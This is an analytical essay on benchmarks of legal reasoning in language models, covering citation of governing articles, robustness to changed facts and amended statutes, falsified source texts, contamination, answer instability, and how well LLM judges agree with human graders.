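One reason to treat research as a separate skill from legal reasoning is that people can have either without the other. A law librarian may find the dog statute in a minute but be unable to argue Jonas's claim, and a student can argue it well from a statute someone else found. Software such as BM25 can also do much of the finding by comparing words, without any legal reasoning. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) lends this view some support. It tested every combination of several search models and several language models. Search quality affected the final answers most, and failed searches caused most of the hallucinations.

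But a researcher has to know what to search for. In the trailer question, a model must recognise what kind of contract the parties have made before it can find the right part of the commercial code. Jonas's lawyer must see that the claim turns on provocation before looking for cases about it. The researcher must then decide whether a decision binds the court, whether its reasoning covers the new facts and which of two authorities prevails. In an exam, these steps would count as issue spotting and application. The thirteen models in Legal Research Bench all had the same tools, but their scores ranged from 12.6 to 42.9 percent.

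It makes sense to separate finding a text from recognising that it governs the case, because the first is mostly technical and the second is part of doctrinal skill. LegalBench-RAG tests little besides finding texts. Legal Research Bench tests both abilities at once, along with tool use and instruction following, so we can't tell from a failed answer which of these the model lacked.

The benchmark's attorneys have already listed the sources that each answer needs. If researchers gave models these sources and repeated the questions, any remaining errors would come from reading, applying and explaining the law. But any improvement in scores would overstate what better search software could achieve, because a list of provisions on finance leases also reveals that the question involves a finance lease.

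## Do correct answers rest on the correct legal grounds?

If a benchmark grades only the result, a model gets full marks even when it finds Clara liable under the general negligence rule instead of the dog statute. A lawyer who made the same argument in court could lose, because negligence requires carelessness and nothing in the facts suggests that Clara was careless. Such mistakes are easier to count in exams on codified law, where each question usually has one governing article, than in open research, where several authorities may support one answer.

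### Right answers, wrong articles

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exams, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Liao took the correct option and governing article for each question from two commercial solution manuals and checked them against the official database of Taiwanese law. Each model answered every question five times. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but not citations, though the models usually cited articles anyway. A program counted a hit if a response cited the governing article, however many others it cited.

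The table shows the criminal-law results as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Right, governing article cited | Right, not cited | Wrong, governing article cited | Wrong, not cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

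Gemma chose the right option in 64.0 percent of its responses and cited the governing article in 36.8 percent, and it did both in 21.6 percent. An ordinary benchmark would report only the first figure. If correct answers rested on the correct article, the citation should be more common among right answers than among wrong ones. For Gemma it was less common, appearing in 34 percent of right answers and 42 percent of wrong ones. For the other models the two shares were almost equal, at 40 and 40 percent for Llama, 39 and 36 for GPT-4o-mini, and 65 and 67 for Qwen. So knowing that one of these models cited the right criminal-law article barely helps a reader predict whether its answer is right.

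Across the four models, 24.0 to 42.4 percent of the criminal-law responses gave the right answer without citing the governing authority, and 15.2 to 21.7 percent cited it but gave the wrong answer. In civil law, right answers without the authority were more common, at 32.7 to 63.1 percent. Wrong answers that cited it made up only 2.7 to 12.1 percent, mainly because three of the models rarely cited the governing article.

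A model can cite the right article and still give the wrong answer. If a question involves a killing, the model can identify the article on murder from that fact alone but misjudge whether the accused acted with intent.

In 42.4 percent of its criminal-law responses, Gemma gave the right answer without citing the governing article. In 15.3 percent it cited no article at all, which is hardly a mistake because the prompt didn't ask for one. In the other 27.1 percent it cited only the wrong articles, which is more serious. Across the four models, such responses made up between 18.0 and 27.1 percent of the criminal-law total.

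On one civil-law question governed by article 1146, Gemma chose the correct option all five times but never cited that article. It cited articles 1101, 1122 and 1123 in one response and 1103, 1129 and 1130 in the next. Seven of the ten possible pairs of responses had no cited article in common. A client would soon lose trust in a lawyer who changed the legal basis of an opinion every time the client asked, even if the advice stayed the same.

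### What an article number proves

Liao then added a sentence to the prompt for the civil-law questions, telling the models they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. The share of responses with an article number fell from 71–90 percent to about 5 percent in Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Qwen's citations fell from 96 to 57 percent and its accuracy by 2.3 points. The models had evidently been citing many articles they were unsure of. Similarly, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that most models given a list of authorities without the correct one still chose from it.

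But a lawyer can know that a dog's keeper is liable without remembering the section number, and a model may also use a rule whose number it can't cite. Of the responses from the three models that dropped their article numbers, 85.7 percent still invoked the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". The experiment therefore shows that article numbers had little influence on which option the models chose, though the law itself may have influenced the choice a lot.

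Qwen's results support this reading. In a separate test, Liao removed the answer options and asked which articles governed the facts. Qwen named the right article for 50 of the 118 civil-law questions. Among its correct multiple-choice answers, it missed the authority 23 percent of the time on those 50 questions and 64 percent of the time on the other 68. Some of the mismatch is therefore a failure to recall where a rule is written down.

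The multiple-choice format probably explains more of the gap between correct answers and correct legal grounds. If GPT-4o-mini knew the answers to 26 percent of the criminal-law questions and guessed the rest, it would get 44.5 percent right, which matches its actual score. About two-fifths of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, and there would be no reason to expect the model to cite the governing article for those. A model can also eliminate options without finding the rule.

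The program may also overstate the mismatch, because it counts a relevant alternative provision as a miss. The four models are small or fairly old, so the rates could be much lower in the best models of 2026. Liao's proposal to report answers and authorities together doesn't depend on the exact rates, and it would be easy to adopt where a benchmark already records the governing article.

Models can also rely on the wrong law when they write their own answers instead of choosing from options. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models take the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. It reports that every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, although the examining committee thought highly of their style and language. The models cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. Because none of the judgments was sound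 overall, the study is not evidence that models reach right answers on bad grounds.

### Complete reasoning and correct predictions

Identifying the right article is only the first step in justifying an answer. In a freedom of expression case, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the state interfered with that freedom and, if so, whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim such as public safety, and was necessary in a democratic society.

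In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 30 recent cases and had it write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. One prompt gave no guidance on method, and another set out the four steps as a legal expert would. In a third setting, the model worked out its own method from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared assessments from 22 of the cases with the Court's reasoning, noting whether each step was present and rating its completeness from 1 to 5.

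GPT-5.4 performed 96 percent of the steps without guidance and at least 99 percent with it. Average completeness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 with the expert's steps, but the predictions did not improve. The model was right in 18 of the 22 cases without guidance and in 17 with the expert's steps. Always answering "violation" would also have been right in 17. Across the 60 assessments the students rated, the correlation between completeness and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Average completeness was 4.27 for assessments with correct predictions and 4.20 for those with wrong ones.

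Sixty assessments are too few to establish that the ratings are unrelated to the accuracy of the predictions. Even if all 60 were independent, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.3. In fact they come from only 22 cases, and only about a dozen of the predictions were wrong. The ratings were also noisy. Most were 4s and 5s, and although the students were usually within a point of each other, they agreed little more than they would by chance. Such noise pushes a correlation towards zero. In this study, the ratings were a poor guide to whether GPT-5.4 predicted correctly, but good reasoning may still help it do so.

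The model's tendency to predict a violation also matters, because when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether it is right depends mostly on the case rather than on its reasoning.

The last step of the expert's prompt, as printed, reverses the legal test by telling the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. GPT-5.4 did as well with this prompt as with the official guide, so it probably did not follow that instruction, unless the mistake is only in the printed version.

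One case illustrates a complete but weak assessment. A Turkish prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. He said they were about physiotherapy exercises and real-estate management. Given the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 analysed the legal basis at length and concluded that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness. That finding would have established a violation, but the model did not adopt it and moved on to the next step. The Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis, partly because the parties agreed on this, which the model had no way to determine. It then found the restriction proportionate because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. Raina and colleagues think the model missed this practical balancing.

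### Does the format explain the difference?

In the German exam cases of BenGER, the quality of a solution's reasoning almost always matched the correctness of its result. Among 6,959 long solutions to the journal cases, Nagl and colleagues found 18 with a correct result but weak subsumption and 16 with sound subsumption but a wrong result, or 0.5 percent in total. Among 6,365 answers to the short yes-or-no questions, they found 175 of the first kind and 222 of the second, or 6.2 percent in total.

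A long solution has to derive its result, so if it misapplies the definition of a keeper, it will probably reach the wrong conclusion about Clara or at least leave a visible gap. A yes-or-no guess is right half the time, whatever reasons follow it. This would explain why mismatches were about thirteen times as common in the short answers. Multiple-choice questions like Liao's should be just as vulnerable to them.

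However, the way BenGER grades answers could produce part of the same pattern. A single language model marks the result and the subsumption together, so a correct result may raise its mark for the reasoning. Liao's program only looks for article numbers, so a correct result cannot influence it. For the short questions, BenGER also instructs its grader to limit the total score severely when the yes-or-no answer is wrong. An earlier version of BenGER, which used a different model as grader, listed both kinds of mismatch among its recurring failures.

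The two studies also measure different things. A solution can apply the wrong norm carefully, so high marks for subsumption don't contradict Liao's finding.

Format alone does not easily explain the Strasbourg assessments, because they are free text too. But a prediction there is correct only if it matches the decision of a court that had seen more of the file, and a well-argued assessment can miss that decision in a close case. In BenGER, the expert and the model work from the same facts, and defensible alternatives receive credit. Format probably explains some of the difference between the studies. Researchers could measure how much by setting the same cases as multiple-choice questions and as essays, and having separate graders mark the reasons and the results.

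### Written reasons and the process behind them

None of these scores shows how a model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 used between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens per Strasbourg case on internal reasoning, often more than it used on the assessment. OpenAI releases at most a short summary of this reasoning, and the summary was empty for half of the cases in the setting without guidance. Raina and colleagues graded only the assessment. They compare the hidden reasoning to a student's notes or a court's private deliberations.

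For many purposes, it is right to grade the written reasons. An appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment, even if the judge decided the case on instinct and found them afterwards. Doctrinal skill includes the ability to justify a result, and a justification can be good or bad however its author reached the result. But how a model reached its answer matters when someone wants to rely on the model in the next case. If the written reasons did not produce the answer, good reasons give little assurance that the next answer will be right.

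When Liao's prompt asked only for the letter of the correct option, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen scored exactly the same in criminal law as they did with written reasoning, and Llama scored 68.8 percent instead of 46.0. The models therefore did not need to write out reasons to reach these scores. However, a model can get the same score with different answers to individual questions, and Liao draws no conclusion about what happens inside the models.

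A better way to learn whether a ground affects an answer is to change the ground and see whether the answer changes. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this kind, LePhilBench. It concerns judges' views of what law is and which sources should count most. The two solutions to Clara's case differ on one such question, whether to follow the law's text or its purpose.

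The benchmark's test set has 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with an opinion of the Court and a dissent that reach opposite answers to the same legal question. Three law-trained annotators placed all 220 opinions on fourteen scales, such as text versus purpose, or loyalty to precedent versus change. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.474). Models that read the same opinions agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The models were also uncertain on the same scales as the annotators, so they can apparently recognise a judge's approach in an opinion.

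Applying a justice's approach is harder for the models. In the second task, a model receives the facts, the question and a profile of an unnamed justice, built from the justice's earlier opinions, and predicts the justice's answer. Without a profile, accuracy must be 50 percent, because the model sees identical material for the majority and the dissent. The ten models then gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, probably because they remembered many of the outcomes. With profiles, average accuracy rose to 61.7 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2 percent.

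Models gave the dissent's answer 41 percent of the time with the dissenter's profile, compared with 17 percent with the profile of the justice who wrote for the Court. But they still gave the wrong answer for most dissenters, so the remembered outcome often influenced their answers more than the stated philosophy did.

It is also unclear how the models used the profiles. The profiles describe only eleven justices, and a model might recognise a justice and recall how they voted. One of the scales contrasts conservatism with liberalism, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing unfamiliar cases and invented profiles, which would make it much harder for a model to succeed from memory.

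## Do scores hold when the statute, the facts or the wording change?

Changing details of Clara's case can show whether a model's answer depends on the right facts. If Jonas stamps on the dog's tail on purpose, he has provoked the dog on either student's reading of "provoked", so a model that held Clara liable for the accident should now reject the claim. If he still steps back by accident, but his name is Piotr and the party is in a park, the model's original answer should stay the same, because neither detail bears on an element of the statute.

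*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the two demands as equations. If f(x) is the model's answer to a case x, and x′ is the altered case, an irrelevant change requires f(x′) = f(x). A relevant change requires f(x′) = y′, where y′ is the correct answer to the altered case. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that always holds the keeper liable passes every test with an irrelevant change, and a model that changes its answer whenever the case changes passes many tests with a relevant one.

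### Statutes written as programs

Each altered case needs its own correct answer, and paying a lawyer to work out thousands of them is expensive. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced SARA, a set of questions on US tax law that offers a way to avoid this expense. It contains nine sections of the tax code, edited to stand on their own, and 376 short cases. In 100 cases the question is how much tax somebody owes, and in the rest it is whether a legal conclusion follows from the facts. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), SARA also includes the statutes and cases written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and running this version gives the correct answer to every case.

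Under one of these rules, printed in *DeonticBench* (2026), a surviving spouse pays 15 percent on taxable income up to $36,900 and 28 percent on income above that, up to $89,150. A surviving spouse with $50,000 of taxable income owes $5,535 plus 28 percent of $13,100, or $9,203. If a tester changes the income, the program calculates the new tax. But people wrote the SARA cases by hand, which kept the set small.

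In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) use a program to write the cases too. The cases concern the property that people who file for bankruptcy in the United States can keep from their creditors. An exemption protects one category of property, often up to a limit, such as $4,450 for a motor vehicle under federal law. States have their own exemptions, and some forbid their residents to use the federal ones.

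The team encoded the federal exemptions and those of five states as structured data. Each entry records the limit, any separate limit per item or for married couples, and whether claiming one exemption rules out another. Annotators also labelled each of more than 500 possessions with every exemption that covers it. The program then picks a debtor, some possessions and a history of past homes, and turns them into prose using sentence templates that a legal professional has checked. Finally, it searches for the legally valid assignment of exemptions that leaves the least property unprotected.

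That search can involve choosing which exemption to apply to which item. Suppose a debtor owns a car worth $4,000 and a guitar worth $1,500. One exemption covers a vehicle up to $4,450, and another covers anything up to $1,500. If the debtor uses the second exemption on the car, the creditors get the guitar.

The five tasks in OpenExempt follow a bankruptcy lawyer's work. A model decides which state's exemptions are available and whether the federal ones are. It then matches exemptions to possessions, calculates how much each exemption protects, finds the smallest total value that can be left unprotected, and writes out the best plan. A tester can supply the answers to earlier steps.

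### Where the models fail

The benchmark has 9,765 cases in nine suites. Three suites raise the overall difficulty from basic to advanced. The other six each vary one thing: the number of past homes, the number of possessions, the steps already solved, or the presence of irrelevant facts, opinions without legal force, or both. Servantez and colleagues tested thirteen models, none newer than GPT-5. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if precision and recall are both high.

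The available exemptions depend on where the debtor lived during the 730 days before filing or, if the debtor moved between states in that time, during the 180 days before that period. All six reasoning models scored at least 0.99 on choosing the exemptions when the debtor's history included one home, but only between 0.67 and 0.71 when it included five. Scores fell most between three homes and four.

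Choosing the wrong state's law causes errors in later steps. In a separate test suite, GPT-5 scored 0.71 on matching possessions to exemptions, but 0.98 when the prompt told it which states' exemptions were available. Nearly all its matching errors therefore came from applying the wrong state's law. The German solutions that worked carefully through the wrong norm had a similar fault.

In one case with irrelevant facts added, Megha and Dalia Joshi moved from Arizona to Wisconsin in September 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2024. Megha went back to Arizona for 28 days to take a boating course, which does not change where the couple live. One of them is named on a savings account with $8,150, but the money belongs to a nephew. The next table shows how well six models wrote the best plan with and without such irrelevant facts.

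| Model | No additions | Irrelevant facts | Opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Servantez and colleagues conclude that models can ignore irrelevant statements in simple tasks but not in complex ones. The results for o3 make this doubtful. When nothing was added to the facts, o3 scored about as well on the plan (0.88) as on the unprotected total (0.87). When irrelevant facts were added, its score for the total fell only to 0.76, while its score for the plan collapsed. So it still usually calculated correctly how much the debtor would lose. A plan lists possessions one by one, and the scoring program may reject any plan that mentions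 the nephew's account, even to say that it needs no exemption. Reading a few dozen of the failed plans would show whether it does.

OpenExempt tests how reliably a model follows precise rules. It leaves out exemptions that depend on judgment, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so it doesn't test how a model applies a word like "provoked".

### Law that has changed

Legislators can also change the law while the facts of a dispute stay the same. In one question from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a German tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice. The objection is valid because the Civil Code has accepted such emails since 1 January 2025. Before then, the tenant would have needed a signed letter. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge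 on duty. The order was unlawful then, but a rule in force since August 2017 would allow it.

Few benchmarks test whether scores hold when the statute, the facts or the wording change. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their answer keys, nine record which version of the statute applies, and none grades models on the version.

Prior and colleagues had a language model write 697 questions, of which legal experts accepted 312. On the 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 reached the right result 40 percent of the time without sources, and none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions have only two possible results, so guessing would do about as well or better. One would expect a score this low from a model that confidently applies the old rule.

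When software supplied the statutes in force on the date in the question, GPT-5.1 got 83 percent of the results right, and almost half of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. Ordinary web search raised its share of correct results only to 47 percent. On the 113 questions governed by an older version of a statute, Claude Opus 4.5 got 35 percent right without sources, partly because it declined to answer 25 of them. It got 64 percent right with web search and about 80 percent with the statutes in force on the relevant date. So most of the wrong results came from using the wrong version of the statute.

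Models can also struggle when the question itself explains the change. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) describe a Korean case and a later change in the law, then ask which of four options gives the times when the act and the trial must have happened for the case to end as it did. On its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 was right 60 percent of the time when the new law governed and 5 percent when the old law did. On the next setting up, with slightly more reasoning, its scores rose to 75 and 43 percent, but it still favored the newer law.

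In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on contract formation in India, but only seven of ten on a topic that the legislature had reformed in 2018. The model's training data must have included the reform, so the paper suggests that decades of older judgments may have outweighed it, though three wrong answers are weak evidence for this explanation.

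### When the supplied text is wrong

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark on environmental law, gives a model the same facts twice, once with the real provision and once with a rewritten one. The model must follow whichever version it receives. The practical tasks in the American bar exam similarly require candidates to follow the law of an invented state.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) ask for the opposite. Their benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. A model answers first without any text, then with the two acts, and then with versions that another model has altered, for example by changing dates, scope or which act takes precedence. The prompt allows the model being tested to disregard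 a text that seems misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | No text | True text | Falsified text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
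| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |

Gemini answered 98.8 percent of the questions about repeals correctly when given the true text, but only 7.1 percent of the same questions when given the falsified text. Overall, it switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on at least 56 percent of the questions when given the falsified text.

Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations and find it worst in the larger models. But the same behaviour earns full marks in WuYu-EnvLE-Bench. A trainee who received a statute with a subtly altered date would probably rely on it too, unless something else in the file contradicted it. The results still show that a model's own knowledge offers little protection against a bad source, so a legal research tool that retrieves an outdated or doctored text will usually repeat the text's mistakes.

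The paper also includes a parallel test in medicine and argues that law is more vulnerable. This holds for Gemini and the two GPT-OSS models, but the other four models did worse with falsified medical texts than with falsified legal ones.

### With and without the precedents

If a model fails a question because it does not know the law, the failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tries to separate legal knowledge from reasoning, using 283 multiple-choice and 169 essay questions from the Korean bar exam. A model answers each question from memory, then again with the precedents cited in an expert's solution, which average between three and four per question. A language model marks the essays against task-specific rubrics, and scores are given as percentages.

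| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | With precedents | Essays, from memory | With precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.9 | 85.2 | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 57.5 | 72.8 |
| A.X 4.0 | 49.1 | 71.3 | 34.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.9 | 76.8 | 40.3 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.9 | 46.4 | 16.1 | 32.6 |

No model answering from memory reached 68.7 percent, which Oh and colleagues give as the human pass mark, but many did when given the precedents. The ranking also changed. On multiple choice, A.X 4.0, a model from a Korean company, scored eight points higher than GPT-5 Mini from memory but more than five points lower with the precedents. It apparently recalled more Korean law but made less use of the text it was given. A firm that already has a good database would therefore have picked the less suitable of the two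 if it had compared only their scores from memory.

The scores with precedents are an imperfect measure of reasoning, though. One essay question depends on whether suing for part of the damages stops the time limit for claiming the rest. A precedent on that point reveals the issue, as a list of finance-lease provisions would in the trailer question. In multiple choice, a precedent may state whether an option is correct, which reduces the task to careful reading. The model also has to recall the statutes, except where a judgment quotes them. Essays require more work after reading the precedents, which may be why the best model still lost a quarter of the points.

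### Has the model seen the question before?

Supplying the law does not help if a model has memorised the answer. Bar exams are often public, and so were LEXam's exams. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in a March 2023 livestream with a tax case. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) identifies it as case number 9 from SARA. OpenAI plainly had access to the case, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 had trained on SARA.

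Molfetta and colleagues removed the questions from the law sections of MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice tests, and left only the four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right option 65 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when it was given the question. It may have memorised the items, or the wrong options may be easy to recognise as bad law. Either way, much of its ordinary score does not depend on the facts in the question.

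Benchmark builders have several ways to guard against memorised answers, and each excludes something different.

| Control | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the questions private | Training on a published answer | Training on similar questions, or a leak through earlier test runs |
| Writing a new exam | Memory of that exam | Memory of the textbook problem behind it |
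| Asking about law amended after training | Memory of the new rule | A lucky guess between two results |
| Generating new cases by program | Memory of the individual case | Familiarity with the statutes and sentence patterns |
| Changing names in a real case | Recognition by name | Recognition by the facts |

The third control gives the strongest protection against recall, but it tests only the small part of the law that has changed. None of the controls measures how much contamination raised an older score. Measuring that would require comparing old and new questions of equal difficulty, and difficulty is hard to match. German journal cases, for instance, were both older and harder than the new cases in BenGER.

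### The same question, asked again

A model can give different answers to the same legal question, even one it has not seen before. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this on 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. One model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments and changed the names. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with settings adjusted to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

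Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. This measure is strict, because it counts a question even if only one of 20 answers differs from the rest. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently in each answer, for example when deciding whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. Both answers to such a question may be defensible, as they are for Jonas's claim. But a client still has reason to worry if a lawyer can send 20 identical requests and get conflicting advice.

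When Oh and colleagues ran GPT-5 three times from memory, its multiple-choice scores varied by only about a point. But individual answers can change while the total stays about the same, so measuring stability requires comparing the runs question by question.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about 138 insurance scenarios, systematically varying the form of the questions, and found the models' judgments of ordinary meaning unstable. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT this kind of question about "landscaping". Real clients vary their wording far more than researchers' paraphrases do, and often tell the story out of order. A judge who consults a model about a word could at least ask in several ways and treat differing answers as a sign that the word may be ambiguous.

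## How far do expert graders agree, and can a model grade in their place?

Experts can give the same law essay very different marks. In 1968 Klein and Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl's survey of legal grading reports the results as reliabilities, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when more of the variation in marks comes from the essays rather than the graders. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's marks and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

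Hufeld (2024) ran a similar test in Germany. Twenty-three graders marked 15 answers to a beginners' mock exam, with 15 or 16 graders marking each answer. They had a model solution but no point scheme. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on a scale of 0 to 18. The pass mark is 4 and distinctions start at 10, so the same answer might fail with one grader and come close to a distinction with another.

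With 15 graders, some extreme marks are likely. Nagl and colleagues add that 42 percent of Hufeld's marks were within one point of the answer's average. If the marks for each answer follow a bell curve, both figures imply that two graders picked at random would differ by about two points.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since examiners may differ on how persuasive the broad reading of "provoked" is. But Nagl also cites studies in which answers got higher marks when they were longer, used more legal jargon or had more legible handwriting. In other studies Nagl cites, graders moved their marks towards one they had already seen.

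### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose two examiners each mark 20 solutions to Clara's case as pass or fail. Both pass 12 solutions and both fail four. Of the other four, each examiner passes two that the other fails. They agree on 80 percent of the solutions, but since each passes 70 percent, they would agree on 58 percent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they reach, which here is (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.52. For marks on a scale, a weighted kappa counts a five-point gap as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap.

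The intraclass correlation is another measure of agreement for marks on a scale. Suppose one examiner gives five solutions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and a more lenient colleague gives each solution 3 points more. The ordinary correlation between their marks is 1, but the version of the intraclass correlation that BenGER uses also counts the difference in strictness. The variance between the solutions is 10 and the variance between the examiners' averages is 4.5, so the intraclass correlation is 10 / 14.5, or 0.69.

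Averaging several graders' marks reduces the noise. If one grader's marks have a reliability of r, the average of k graders has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For 17 graders with a reliability of 0.58 each, the formula gives 0.96, which matches the figure for Klein and Hart's panel. Three such graders would reach 0.81.

Noise in the human marks limits how closely any model can match them. Even a grader that knew the exact merit of every essay would give marks that correlated at only about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with those of one of Klein and Hart's professors, but at 0.98 with the panel's average. Because an average is easier to agree with, a model can agree with a panel's average better than two experts agree with each other without being better than an expert. A fair test would measure how well the model and another expert each agree with the same average.

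Disagreement between graders also affects comparisons between models and human candidates. If one examiner marks a model's solution and another marks a student's, a two-point difference is no larger than the typical difference between Hufeld's graders on a single text.

### Testing an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers. To validate one, researchers have people and the judge mark the same sample of answers, then compare the results. A correlation or a kappa measures agreement but doesn't establish how much is enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no result on whether the judge can replace human graders. It needs at least three human graders and preferably 50 to 100 answers.

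The tester leaves out one grader and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or that grader came closer to the remaining graders' marks. If the other two graders gave an answer 6 and 8 points, the excluded grader gave it 3 and the judge gave it 7, the judge wins that answer. The tester repeats this for every grader. The judge beats a grader if its share of wins, plus a margin that allows for the higher cost of human grading, is significantly higher than the grader's share. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the graders.

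Passing the test shows that a judge is close to the human graders, which is weak evidence if they hardly agree with each other. Suppose graders' marks have a reliability of 0.5, so that half of the variation comes from the graders. A judge that gave every answer the average mark, without reading any, would then come closer to the other graders about as often as the excluded grader would. It could pass with a margin in its favour and enough answers. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which adapts the procedure to cases where different people grade different answers, therefore recommends always reporting human agreement next to the result. It also warns that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human graders.

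### How five benchmarks checked their judges

| Benchmark | Human check | Agreement among people | Result for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXam | 3 experts, 50 answers | Weighted kappa 0.49 | Closer than the excluded expert on 68–74% of answers |
| BenGER | 3 reviewers for each of 45 solutions | Intraclass correlation 0.63 | Correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average |
| GreekBarBench | 2 lawyers, 87 questions | Soft pairwise accuracy 0.85 | Soft pairwise accuracy 0.86 |
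| Legal Research Bench | 3 attorneys, 341 criteria | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.72 with the attorneys' majority |
| Magis-Bench | None | None | Agreement with other LLM judges only |

LEXam's combination of three models passed the alternative annotator test most clearly, beating all three experts without any margin in its favour. The experts, who all had Swiss law degrees, differed from each other by an average of 1.95 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Their weighted kappa of 0.49 is close to the level at which giving every answer the same mark would do as well as an expert. But a constant mark would beat an expert on only about half of the answers, and the combined models beat each expert on at least 68 percent, so they were probably responding to real differences in quality.

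Fan and colleagues also tested other models and combinations on the same 50 answers, which may make the chosen judge look slightly better than it is. The models differed in strictness, and GPT-4o was the most generous. The models' grades differed most from the experts' on answers where the experts disagreed with each other.

The evidence for BenGER's judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is mixed. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three blind reviewers. Given how well the reviewers agreed, a fourth reviewer's marks should correlate with that average at about 0.73, so the judge did about as well as another person would. Its average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', so it was not too generous overall.

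On the 15 model-written solutions, however, the correlation was only 0.64. The judge passed the alternative annotator test on the 30 human-written solutions, half of them written with AI help, by beating three of the five reviewers, but it beat none on the model-written solutions. This is a problem for the benchmark because its main ranking is based entirely on marks for model-written solutions.

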